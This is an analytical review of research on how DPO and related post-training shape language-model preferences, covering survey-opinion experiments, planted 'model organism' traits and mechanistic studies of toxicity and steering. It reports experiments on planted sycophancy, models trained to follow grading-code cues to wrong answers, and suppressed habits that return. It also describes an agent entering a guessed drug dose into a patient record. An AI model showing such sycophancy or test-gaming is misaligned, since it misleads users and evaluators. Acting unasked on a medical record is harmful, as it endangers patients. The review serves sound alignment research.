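Real preference data rarely favour one opinion in every pair. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of pairs that favoured each opinion. They used OpinionQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and records how different groups of Americans answered. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people who have a college degree with people who don't, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

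The experimenters trained on half of the questions for each attribute and kept the other half for testing. To get enough data, they had a model rephrase each training question in 25 ways. Each preference pair contained the most common answer from each group. The experimenters varied the share of pairs in which one group's answer was the chosen one, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For example, the Democratic answer might be chosen in 70% of the pairs and the Republican answer in the other 30%.

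The three base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All went through SFT first, because base models don't reliably reply with an option number. They were then trained with DPO, GRPO, or both, in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. Unless a test required otherwise, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so that the last stage would start from a model without a strong preference for either group.

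Liu and colleagues scored each model by the group whose answers it matched more often. If n₁ answers match the first group's most common answer and n₂ match the second group's, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. Before the final stage, the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models had Democratic agreement scores of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.47 on the questions used for training.

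Choosing questions on which the groups' most common answers differ can produce scores that make the groups seem further apart than they are, because two groups with similar distributions of opinion can still have different most common answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), which also applies DPO to OpinionQA, instead selects the 500 training questions and 160 test questions on which the parties' full answer distributions differ most.

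### Another meaning of amplification

Liu and colleagues report that all their training paths amplify opinion imbalances. They use the word differently from most of the debate about DPO. Their amplification score compares the trained model with the training data, where p is the first group's share of the labels:

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

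The score is positive when the model is more one-sided than its data. It doesn't depend on the model's own lean before training. For example, when 60% of the labels favoured Democrats, DPO raised the Llama model's agreement from 0.51 to 0.75. The amplification score is 0.15, the difference between 0.75 and 0.60. But the model had almost no lean before training, so DPO created a preference rather than amplifying an existing one. With 40% Democratic labels, the same starting model ended at 0.24, so a 20-point change in the labels reversed which party its answers favoured.

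A model's existing lean can also grow without amplification in this sense. For example, a model that moves from 0.55 to 0.65 after training on data that are 70% Democratic has an amplification score of −0.05 (0.65 − 0.70). The paper's amplification scores are therefore not evidence that DPO amplifies existing preferences.

On the training questions, DPO after balanced SFT produced some of the highest scores. The Llama model's agreement after this training exceeded the share in the data by about 18 percentage points on each of the three attributes, averaged over the mixtures from 10% to 90%. The largest possible average is 25 points. SFT alone gave 13 to 16 points, and training that ended with DPO and then GRPO gave 0 to 6.

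Part of this excess arises because the score counts only the model's top answer to each question. A model that learned to give the Democratic answer 60% probability and the Republican answer 40% on every question would score 1.0, because the Democratic answer would always be its top choice. Liu and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores from the models' full answer distributions. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but it didn't disappear.

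If the model simply learned the more common label for each question, that would explain much of the rest. Each question has 25 variants. If the experimenters assigned the labels to them at random, Democrats would have the majority of labels on about 85% of the questions at a 60% share and on 98% at a 70% share. A model that always gave a question's majority label would then score 0.85 and 0.98. The Llama model scored 0.75 for party at a 60% share and 0.97 for education at a 70% share. The log-odds rule predicts the same tendency, since at Liu and colleagues' beta of 0.1 a 70% majority adds 8.5 to the lean, which turns even odds into about 4,800 to 1.

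Amplification disappeared when the training answers included a short chain of reasoning and the models wrote one before choosing an option. The models' agreement then roughly matched the share of agreement in the data, and it was slightly less one-sided than the data for the training paths that ended in DPO.

### Questions absent from training

On questions kept out of training, the models' agreement also moved toward the labels, but less. It changed most as the share went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. For the Llama model, averaged over all paths and mixtures, agreement on party questions was 0.36 away from the neutral 0.5 for questions used in training and 0.19 away for those kept out. For education questions, the distances were 0.37 and 0.09. Training on pairs thus also changed answers to questions outside the training set, which the log-probability studies couldn't establish.

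It is less clear that the models carried over opinions. Liu and colleagues retested the trained models with the answer options in reverse order. A model that had learned an opinion should have picked the same answer under its new number. In most cases the result reversed, so that a model trained mostly on Democratic answers now sided with Republicans. Survey options usually run along a scale, such as from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the models seem to have learned partly to prefer high or low numbers. That preference could carry over to new questions wherever one group's answers tend to be at the same end of the scale. On the religion questions used for training, for example, the evangelical answer had the higher number 67% of the time.

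Replacing the option numbers with letters also weakened the effect, narrowing the range of agreement scores across the mixtures by at most 0.19 after SFT alone, but by 0.31 to 0.60 on the longer training paths compared. Changing the wording of the instructions made much less difference. Ready-made instruction-tuned versions of the models also changed many of their answers when the order of the options changed. This sensitivity to order makes the multiple-choice results weaker evidence about values than the free-text answers in *Value Drifts*, which didn't involve numbered options.

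### Undoing an earlier preference

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the starting lean, the most useful experiment begins with models that already favour one side. Liu and colleagues used SFT to train 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on party questions, each with a different mixture, which produced Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further with all 11 mixtures.

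The table shows which party a model favoured after this further training, depending on whether its first round of SFT contained only Republican or only Democratic answers. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Starting preference | Further training | 50% opposing labels | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | SFT | Neutral | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
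| Republican | DPO | Republican | Republican | Neutral | Democratic | Democratic |
| Republican | GRPO | Republican | Republican | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| Democratic | SFT | Neutral | Republican | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| Democratic | DPO | Democratic | Democratic | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| Democratic | GRPO | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | Neutral | Neutral |

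A second round of SFT made each of the 11 versions roughly neutral at some mixture between 40% and 60%, while balanced DPO data left the earlier preferences nearly intact. This difference follows from the two objectives. SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, so balanced data pull any model towards an even split. DPO adds the log-odds of the labels, divided by beta, to the model's existing lean, and those log-odds are zero when the labels are evenly split.

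The thresholds also fit the rule. At a beta of 0.1, a 60% majority adds 4.1 to the lean and a 70% majority adds 8.5. A 60% majority was too small to neutralise either model and 70% was about enough, so their starting leans should be roughly 4 to 8.5, equivalent to a probability of between 98% and 99.98% for the preferred party's answer. That is plausible after SFT on one party's answers alone. The estimate assumes that DPO came close to its optimum, which three passes through the data don't guarantee, but the pattern is what we would expect from the mathematics. It also held for models with weaker preferences, which needed smaller opposing majorities.

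GRPO couldn't shift the Republican model even when every label was Democratic. It trains only on answers that the model itself samples, and this model almost never gave a Democratic one. DPO pairs contain the opposing answer whether or not the model would produce it. So in this setting, DPO could install a preference that GRPO couldn't.

DPO's reversals were easy to undo, however. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone from Republican to Democratic under DPO and halved the change that DPO had made to their weights. The models returned to the Republican answer on 94% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. When a second round of SFT had caused the same reversal, halving its change brought back only 38%. For reversals from Democratic to Republican, the figures were 59% for DPO and 39% for SFT. Fine-tuning the models that DPO had turned Democratic on just 40 examples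 of Republican answers to other questions flipped 63% of their Democratic answers. Prompts telling them that most people or most researchers gave the Republican answer, or ordering them to choose it, flipped only about 2%.

Simple arithmetic may be enough to explain the first result, so it doesn't necessarily show that the Republican preference was still there underneath. If a model's lean towards Democrats starts at −8 and DPO adds 13.9, it ends at +5.9. Halving the weight change roughly halves the shift, which leaves the model at about −1 and Republican again. Any reversal can be undone this way if the shift was less than twice the starting lean. Under either reading, a model can keep its new preference under every prompt a tester tries and still return to its old one after a small change to its weights.

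The two studies support a position between creating preferences and amplifying existing ones. How much DPO changes a model's opinions depends largely on how much the responses in each training pair differ in stance. Pairs that hardly differ change the opinions little, while pairs that take opposite sides can reverse them. The model's initial preference still limits this change, because the labels have to outweigh it before the model changes sides. Liu and colleagues, who set both the initial preference and the label majority, provide stronger evidence for this limit than Bhatia and colleagues, who found that the Llama model moved about as readily against its initial stance as with it.

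### Where the starting lean came from

Neither study provides strong evidence that a particular opinion came from pretraining. Liu and colleagues tried to measure the base models' opinions before fine-tuning, but all three models picked the first option on at least 95% of the questions, regardless of its content. In their experiments, they had used SFT to instill the preferences that DPO then had to overcome. Bhatia and colleagues got usable answers from base models by adding the word "Response:" to the prompt. They found that SFT changed those stances quickly, which means that much of what their models favored at the start of DPO also came from SFT.

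A supplementary experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to normal practice. They repeated all the training paths with instruction-tuned models, which had been through their developers' post-training and already had preferences. On questions outside the training data, these models' agreement was on average 0.14 from neutral, compared with 0.08 for the models that had only had balanced SFT. After SFT on the same mixtures, the instruction-tuned and base versions differed by only 0.02 on average. They differed more after DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the labels were Republican. Liu and colleagues suggest that the initial preferences explain this. If so, some trace of those preferences remained after balanced SFT, which should have removed them, and became visible only once DPO had added to it.

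A starting lean can even come from data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of trained Llama models, one favouring each group, answer questions on general knowledge, word reference and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers, and these students picked up a little of their teachers' preferences. Where the teachers in a pair differed by 63 percentage points in agreement, the students differed by between 1.5 and 5.6 points on average. DPO on such a student would start from a lean that no one could find by reading its SFT data.

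## Experiments that plant a trait before DPO

It is hard to tell what DPO added to a model's starting preference when nobody knows where that preference came from. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a trait into a model and measuring it before and after DPO. Liu and colleagues did this with party preferences. Others have planted superstition, flattery and cheating on tests, and they often call the resulting models "model organisms". Researchers can use DPO labels that favour the trait to study how DPO strengthens it, or labels that oppose the trait to test whether DPO removes it or only makes it harder to detect.

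### Models trained on their own answers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when each new model is trained on the previous model's answers. They planted seven traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and a habit of giving risky financial advice. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed its trait on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the model in which they had first planted the trait.

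Imitation rarely strengthened a trait. In one setting, a small-scale version of pretraining on web text, models wrote free-form documents and the next models trained on them. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. SFT on chat answers also amplified a trait occasionally, but not reliably. Roe and colleagues repeated the SFT runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original model with the planted trait, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model. In the standard version of both settings, every round started again from the initial model, so only the text carried the trait forward.

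They tried DPO on four of the traits, continuing each round from the previous round's model. The chosen answers came from that model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Now the traits grew over a wide range of settings. Superstition and the mystical tone sometimes reached an extreme level, misanthropy rose moderately, and the risky advice rose only slightly. When each round restarted from the initial model, the scores mostly stayed flat. Continuing from the previous model isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait, since document training without restarts produced no significant amplification.

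The labels explain much of the difference. Nobody judged these answers, and a label records only which model wrote the answer. Anything more common in the latest model's answers than in the initial model's therefore looks preferred. Suppose the latest model shows a trait in a share p of its answers and the initial model in a share q. Among pairs in which only one answer has the trait, the log-odds that it is the chosen answer are

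ln [ p / (1 − p) ] − ln [ q / (1 − q) ],

which is the latest model's lean towards the trait minus the initial model's. The labels reward distance from the starting point, and the further the model has moved, the more strongly they favour the trait.

Suppose the trait appears in 12% of the latest model's answers and 10% of the initial model's, an odds ratio of only about 1.23. By the log-odds rule, at a beta of 0.1, this difference would still add about 2 to the trait's log-odds, raising its rate from 12% to 51% in one round. The next round would then start with a much larger gap between the two models.

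By the same rule, restarting shouldn't help much, because adding 2 to the initial model's lean still gives 46%. Roe and colleagues probably saw so little growth after restarts because their rounds, many of which used only 80 to 160 pairs, were too short to approach the optimum. If each round moves the lean by only 0.5, a model that continues gains 0.5 every round, while one that restarts always ends up 0.5 above the initial model. The only restarted setup in which a trait grew fits this explanation, since it combined a large dataset with a learning rate that didn't decay. Even there, growth stopped after the second round. Restarting may therefore protect less in heavier training than these results suggest.

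Each round of continued DPO amplified a tendency that its reference model already had. But the early models scored about the same as the initial one for superstition and the mystical tone. Someone who compared only the initial and final models would have concluded that DPO created the trait.

Coherence ratings stayed fairly high in most of the superstition runs, although sentences became much shorter in some DPO runs. As the trait grew, the models' range of plausible next tokens at first widened, so the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on a few outputs, can't fully explain the growth.

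### When the loss falls and the trait stays

DPO did worst at removing a trait in preliminary experiments from 2026, which the researchers describe as ongoing work. They used SFT to train three models to give a wrong answer whenever a cue in the prompt pointed to it. The cue was a snippet of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of a supposed authority. After this training, the models followed the cue almost every time. DPO favouring correct answers cut the behaviour by less than 4% in eight of the nine combinations of model and cue, whereas SFT on correct answers cut it by 63% to 94%. In the ninth combination, DPO reduced the rate from 99% to 31%, but a later round of DPO that was meant to be harmless brought it back to 90.5%.

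The researchers blame margin saturation, in which the DPO loss approaches its minimum while the model still gives the bad answer. This is an extreme case of the premature satisfaction that affects pairs with a large starting gap in favour of the rejected answer. If planting a trait has made the bad answer 485 million times as probable as the honest one (a lean of 20), a shift of 15 towards honesty still leaves the bad answer with over 99% of the probability. The table shows the loss and the pair's weight in the gradient after that shift. Before training, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5 for any beta.

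| Beta | Loss after a shift of 15 | Weight after a shift of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.621 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |

At a beta of 1, training has practically stopped while the behaviour is still intact. At 0.01, the pair keeps most of its weight, so saturation shouldn't prevent further progress. Yet DPO also failed at 0.01 in a sweep on the two smaller models, even after ten passes through the data, so something else must have contributed. The runs on the largest model are also in doubt because their recorded loss falls to −7.70. The standard DPO loss can't be negative, so these runs either used a different loss or logged a different quantity.

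DPO can reverse a planted trait. Liu and colleagues used it to reverse planted party preferences when enough of the labels opposed them. The strength of the planted trait probably matters a great deal.

### A trait that returned in five steps

DPO did better against a weaker planted trait in *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a one-person study of Qwen3-8B. SFT raised the model's overall rate of sycophantic answers from 25.6% to 46.7%, and DPO on 3,074 pairs lowered it to 26.8%. The planted flattery also spread to a kind of task absent from the SFT data. The model's rate of praising fallacious arguments rose from 3% to 39% after SFT, then fell to 4% after DPO.

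The same run shows another way the loss can fall without a matching change in behaviour. The implicit reward margin reached 7.13 on the training pairs, which at a beta of 0.1 means the lean on those pairs moved by about 71. On the test questions, the odds of a sycophantic answer fell by a factor of only 2.4. Most of the shift must have come from features specific to the training pairs, such as their wording. This can happen at any beta, so it might also help explain the failures at a beta of 0.01.

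The author then looked for traces of the trait inside the model by training a probe on the planted model. A probe is a simple classifier, and this one predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be sycophantic. It scored 0.677 on the DPO model and 0.611 on the original model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The author also retrained both models on the sycophantic data. After 5 steps, the DPO model was more sycophantic than the original was after 50.

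The relearning result doesn't prove that the trait survived DPO intact. The DPO model had seen the same sycophantic data during planting, so it may have relearned familiar wording rather than a hidden tendency to flatter. It also started slightly ahead, agreeing with wrong suggestions in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Retraining both models on new examples of flattery would have been a fairer test.

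The probe result is less certain. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, a sequel by the same author, proposed that DPO preserves the planted pattern because its reference model is itself sycophantic. As evidence, it reported that the probe scored only 0.503 after SimPO, which has no reference model. But in a later rerun, reported in *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the probe scored 0.676 after SimPO and 0.784 after DPO. DPO's score had changed by more than the original gap between the DPO model and the untouched one. IPO had the lowest score in the rerun, 0.538, even though it uses a reference model and reduced sycophancy slightly less than DPO did. By then the author doubted that "suppressed or removed" was the right question.

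Models can also relearn a habit after SFT has suppressed it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 examples to plant a habit of following hints to wrong answers in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They didn't test DPO, but SFT cut the habit from 70.3% to 5.9%. Training on 2,000 examples of the habit then raised it to 35.5%, so if the training settings were comparable, the model relearned the habit more slowly than it first learned it. Interpreting relearning therefore requires measuring how fast a model without the planted habit learns it.

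A model's history can nevertheless affect how hard its preferences are to reverse. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favoured Republican answers after two stages of training. A short fine-tuning on opposing answers flipped 20% of answers in models that had favoured Republicans since the first stage, and 36% in models that had started out neutral. These averages cover several training methods, not just DPO. The results suggest that a preference is harder to reverse if later training reinforced it than if later training created it.

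### Caution that outlasted training for helpfulness

Researchers can also use DPO to plant the trait. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to make four open models more cautious, then ran it again to make them more helpful. The models worked as agents on 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked the user instead.

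Plaut measured how much of this caution survived the second stage:

persistence = [ safety(S, then H) − safety(H) ] / [ safety(S) − safety(H) ],

where S is training for safety and H is training for helpfulness. A value of 0 means that the second stage undid the first, and a value of 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84 at both betas tested, 0.05 and 0.1. In the reverse order, hardly any of the helpfulness gains survived safety training: 0.11 at the lower beta and 0.04 at the higher.

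The labels explain why caution lasted through the second stage better than the choice of reference model does. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so labels for helpfulness carried little information about caution. By the log-odds rule, such labels leave an existing tendency unchanged, as balanced labels did for Liu and colleagues. The second stage did use the cautious model as its reference, but Plaut points out that the first stage was tied to its own starting model in the same way and still changed behaviour much more.

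By the same reasoning, however, helpfulness should survive safety training, and it mostly didn't. Whichever stage came first, the models ended up close to those trained for safety alone. We would see the same result if the helpfulness training had little effect. One evaluator scored the four models between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 on helpfulness and between 1.4 and 1.7 on safety, so they had less room to improve on helpfulness. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was ineffective but hasn't ruled it out. The persistence of caution is therefore weaker evidence about DPO than it appears from the 84% figure.

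### How planted traits differ from natural ones

Planting a trait establishes its origin only if the model lacked the trait beforehand, and often the model already had it. Qwen3-8B gave sycophantic answers about a quarter of the time before it was trained to flatter. Before He and colleagues planted anything, GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint on 26.1% of the questions it answered correctly without one. In the preliminary removal experiments, which used a different test, the same model already showed the behavior being tested in 88.5% to 98% of cases, so what DPO failed to remove there may have been mostly the older tendency. Because these experiments amplified an existing tendency before testing DPO on it, they can't cleanly separate the planted part from the rest.

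A planted trait may also be stored differently from one that a model learned over trillions of tokens of pretraining. He et al. provide some evidence that traits vary in how they are stored, or at least in how durable they are. Besides the hint-following model, they trained a version of GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They reduced both traits with SFT and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary reasoning problems. Hint-following then rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, while harmful advice fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. If two planted traits can respond so differently to the same later training, neither is a reliable guide to how a natural trait would respond.

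The planted-trait experiments can't establish where Olmo 3's sycophancy came from, because in each of them the researchers' own fine-tuning produced at least part of the model's tendency toward the trait. An experiment closer to Olmo 3's training would plant the trait in pretraining text and then put the model through SFT and DPO. Roe and colleagues planted traits through documents, but they ran DPO separately, on models that were already instruction-tuned.

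## Changes inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write or the probabilities they assign to answers. Researchers can also compare a model's internal workings before and after DPO. If DPO only strengthens existing tendencies, the model's original mechanisms should remain, with a small adjustment added to them. Several studies have found this, but the finding is compatible with DPO creating a preference.

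### Activations, directions and probes

For every token it processes, a language model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. The values at any point are the model's activations. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers and a list of 1,024 numbers. The model uses the list after the last layer to score possible next tokens.

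A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and properties of the text often correspond to directions in that space. For example, the activations might lie further along one direction when the text is ruder. Researchers find such directions by training a probe, or by subtracting the average activation for polite text from the average for rude text. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

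A probe can show that a model represents something, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can add or subtract a direction (steering) or copy activations from one model into another (activation patching).

### Toxic text in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a probe that distinguished toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy, then used the probe's direction to search the model's weights.

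Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 4,096 neurons in this model. Neuron i has a key vector, kᵢ, that determines when it activates, and a value vector, vᵢ, that it adds to the residual stream, x:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with activation mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x).

The function g leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero. Some value vectors were similar to the probe's direction, and the tokens they promoted most were swear words and insults. Lee and colleagues subtracted one of these vectors from the last layer's activations, which lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

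DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. Many neurons contributed to this shift, most of them nearly inactive. For example, if 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves each value vector by −0.02 along some direction, each neuron adds 0.002 in that direction, and together they shift the residual stream by 2.

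Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10 raised the toxicity score back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. This is consistent with how quickly models relearn suppressed habits. But multiplying those keys by 10 would probably make any version of GPT-2 more toxic. The test shows that the toxic neurons still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

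The training data in this study also bear on whether DPO amplified an existing preference. There was no SFT stage, so the reference model was the base model. The chosen answers were GPT-2's own most probable continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones came from GPT-2 while a classifier steered it towards toxicity. DPO therefore strengthened the model's existing default on those prompts. Researchers had selected the test prompts, however, for drawing out toxic text. DPO weakened the model's tendency towards toxic text on these prompts and may have reversed it, but average toxicity scores can't show whether it did.

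### The rest of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect on toxicity the toxic neurons explain. They ran DPO on four pretrained models with the same preference pairs. In each original model, they then set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this change should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

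| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect that these neurons explain | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original model with all four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

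The toxic neurons explained at most a quarter of the effect, and in two of the models almost none of it. The rest came from tiny changes across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of all neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, while the others pushed it more. The reductions slightly outweighed the increases, so toxicity fell overall.

Yang and colleagues divide the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add a little toxicity if its activation is slightly negative. DPO raised the activations of such neurons and lowered those of neurons that point towards toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, 90% of the helpful neurons had negative activations, so a search for strongly active toxic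 neurons would have missed them.

Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect or exceeded it, as the last row shows. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yang and colleagues patched only neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved toward it. Their other experiment used no information from the DPO models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, using only the pretrained model's toxicity probe to choose the direction. They chose the two percentages by comparing results. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had under DPO, and text quality declined slightly.

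These models therefore represented toxicity before DPO, and that representation was sufficient to control how toxic their output was. This doesn't mean they already preferred polite text, since reversing the edits made with the same probe would presumably make them more toxic.

### A single steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *D-STEER* that DPO works by adding roughly the same vector to a model's activations for every prompt. They conclude that it teaches models how to behave without changing what they believe.

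Their derivation uses the same last-layer algebra as Razin and colleagues' account of likelihood displacement. If h is the last layer's residual stream and e_a is the output vector for token a, then the log-odds of token a over token b are

log π(a) − log π(b) = h · (e_a − e_b).

When a is the chosen token and b the rejected one, the DPO gradient pushes h in the direction e_a − e_b.

They ran DPO on Llama 2 7B with two sets of conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH data. For each test prompt, they measured how the last layer's activations differed between the original and the trained model, then averaged these shifts into one vector, v*. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v*. A singular value decomposition, which splits a set of shifts into independent directions ordered by size, also found one dominant direction, with the second less than a tenth as large. Adding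 a steering vector to the original model improved its alignment scores up to a point, after which its answers drifted off topic. Subtracting one from the trained model nearly restored the original behaviour.

The derivation is correct for a choice between two tokens that follow the same text. In longer answers, the preceding text differs once the answers diverge, so h also differs and the formula no longer applies. The vector e_a − e_b also varies from pair to pair. The algebra does not make these vectors point the same way, so the case for a single vector depends on the experiments.

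The experiments don't rule out other explanations. If each shift consists of a part common to all prompts and a prompt-specific part at right angles to it, a cosine similarity of 0.94 allows the specific part to be 36% as large as the common part, since 1/√(1 + 0.36²) ≈ 0.94. The common part may also have little to do with the preference labels. Llama 2 7B is a base model, and training it on conversations probably also teaches it to reply like an assistant, which would shift its activations in a similar way on every prompt. Raina and colleagues ran no control, such as DPO on the same pairs with shuffled labels, to separate this effect from that of the labels. They also set beta to 1, ten times the default in Rafailov and colleagues' work. Fitting the labels then takes only a tenth of the usual shift, so their results may not extend to ordinary DPO runs.

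The reversal result may follow almost automatically from how v* is defined. If v* is the average difference between the two models' last-layer activations, subtracting it from the trained model's activations gives roughly the original model's activations, and those determine the next token. Any training that shifts the activations in a similar way for most prompts would pass this test, including training that changed a model's beliefs. The test would be more informative if v* were an average of the vectors e_a − e_b, but *D-STEER* uses the symbol for both quantities.

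Raina and colleagues did not measure belief either. They used alignment ratings from another model, toxicity scores, overlap with reference answers, and benchmarks of truthfulness and helpfulness, all of which assess what the model writes. To show that DPO changes behaviour but not belief, they would have needed a separate measure of belief that stayed the same while behaviour changed. For example, they might have tested whether a model's new position affects its answers to related factual questions.

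A fixed shift in the last layer also couldn't produce some of the preferences DPO has trained, because it would raise or lower each token's score by the same amount on every prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on survey questions, a fixed preference for higher or lower option numbers would have matched one religious group's answers about 67% of the time. After DPO, the Llama model matched the group the labels favoured on roughly 93% of the religion questions it had trained on, averaged over the mixtures, so it must have learned something that depended on the question. A vector added in a middle layer could do more, because later layers could turn it into different tokens for different questions.

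Even if *D-STEER* is right about the mechanism, a single vector can create or reverse a preference as easily as it can amplify one. Adding a vector v to the activations adds v · (e_a − e_b) to the log-odds. Like the shift from the labels under the log-odds rule, this amount doesn't depend on what the log-odds were before.

### More than a uniform shift

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In each layer, they subtracted the activations at the end of the rejected answer from those at the end of the chosen one, and trained a probe to identify the chosen answer from the difference. After DPO, the probe did worse on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, though not on SmolLM3. A constant vector added to all activations would cancel out in the subtraction and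 leave the probe's performance unchanged, so DPO did more than add such a vector in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models using a common set of features. Most features were present both before and after DPO, but DPO had rotated many of these shared features. This also suggests that DPO does more than shift activations uniformly. The evidence is correlational, since they didn't intervene on the features, and it comes from models that had already been instruction-tuned. Some of their other results are difficult to interpret because they discuss feature number 15,132, although the dictionary they specify has only 4,096 features.

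Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, did intervene. They gave Llama 3 8B 300 questions along with documents that contradicted what it had learned in training. The desired behaviour was to answer from the document. They switched off one attention layer at a time and measured the change in

C = (score of the document's answer) − (score of the competing answer).

A layer supports the document's answer if turning it off lowers C, and works against that answer if turning it off raises C. On 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer raised C and another lowered it, each by more than 0.5. The model before DPO therefore contained processes that favoured each answer, and its output depended on their balance.

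DPO changed each layer's effect by 1.00 on average, and 8 of the 32 layers switched between favoring and opposing the document's answer. Eleven layers still opposed that answer on average after training. The old tendency had less influence but remained, much as Lee and colleagues found for toxicity. The changes were still substantial, and the cosine similarity between old and new weights would not have shown which layers had switched.

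Zhang and colleagues also trained small controllers, with 256 to 16,384 parameters, that adjust activations in a few places while the weights stay frozen. The table shows how often the models gave the document's answer.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 59% | 39% |
| After DPO | 89% | 79% |
| Original model with the better controller | 83% | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment often means bringing out behaviour that a model can already produce. That is reasonable as a claim about ability. But if we count all other answers as the alternative, Llama leaned towards the document from the start and Qwen leaned away from it. DPO and the small controllers thus amplified Llama's preference and reversed Qwen's, so the size of an intervention doesn't show whether it amplified a preference or reversed one.

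The controllers weren't perfect substitutes for DPO either. One Llama version's answers contained the document's answer 82% of the time but never consisted of it alone, while 44% of the DPO model's answers were just the document's answer. All the starting models in this study had been through SFT or instruction tuning, so the competing processes might not come from pretraining.

### Old features with new connections

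Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, compared six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their chat versions to find out what fine-tuning reuses from pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers trained the dictionaries on the base models, then applied them to the chat versions.

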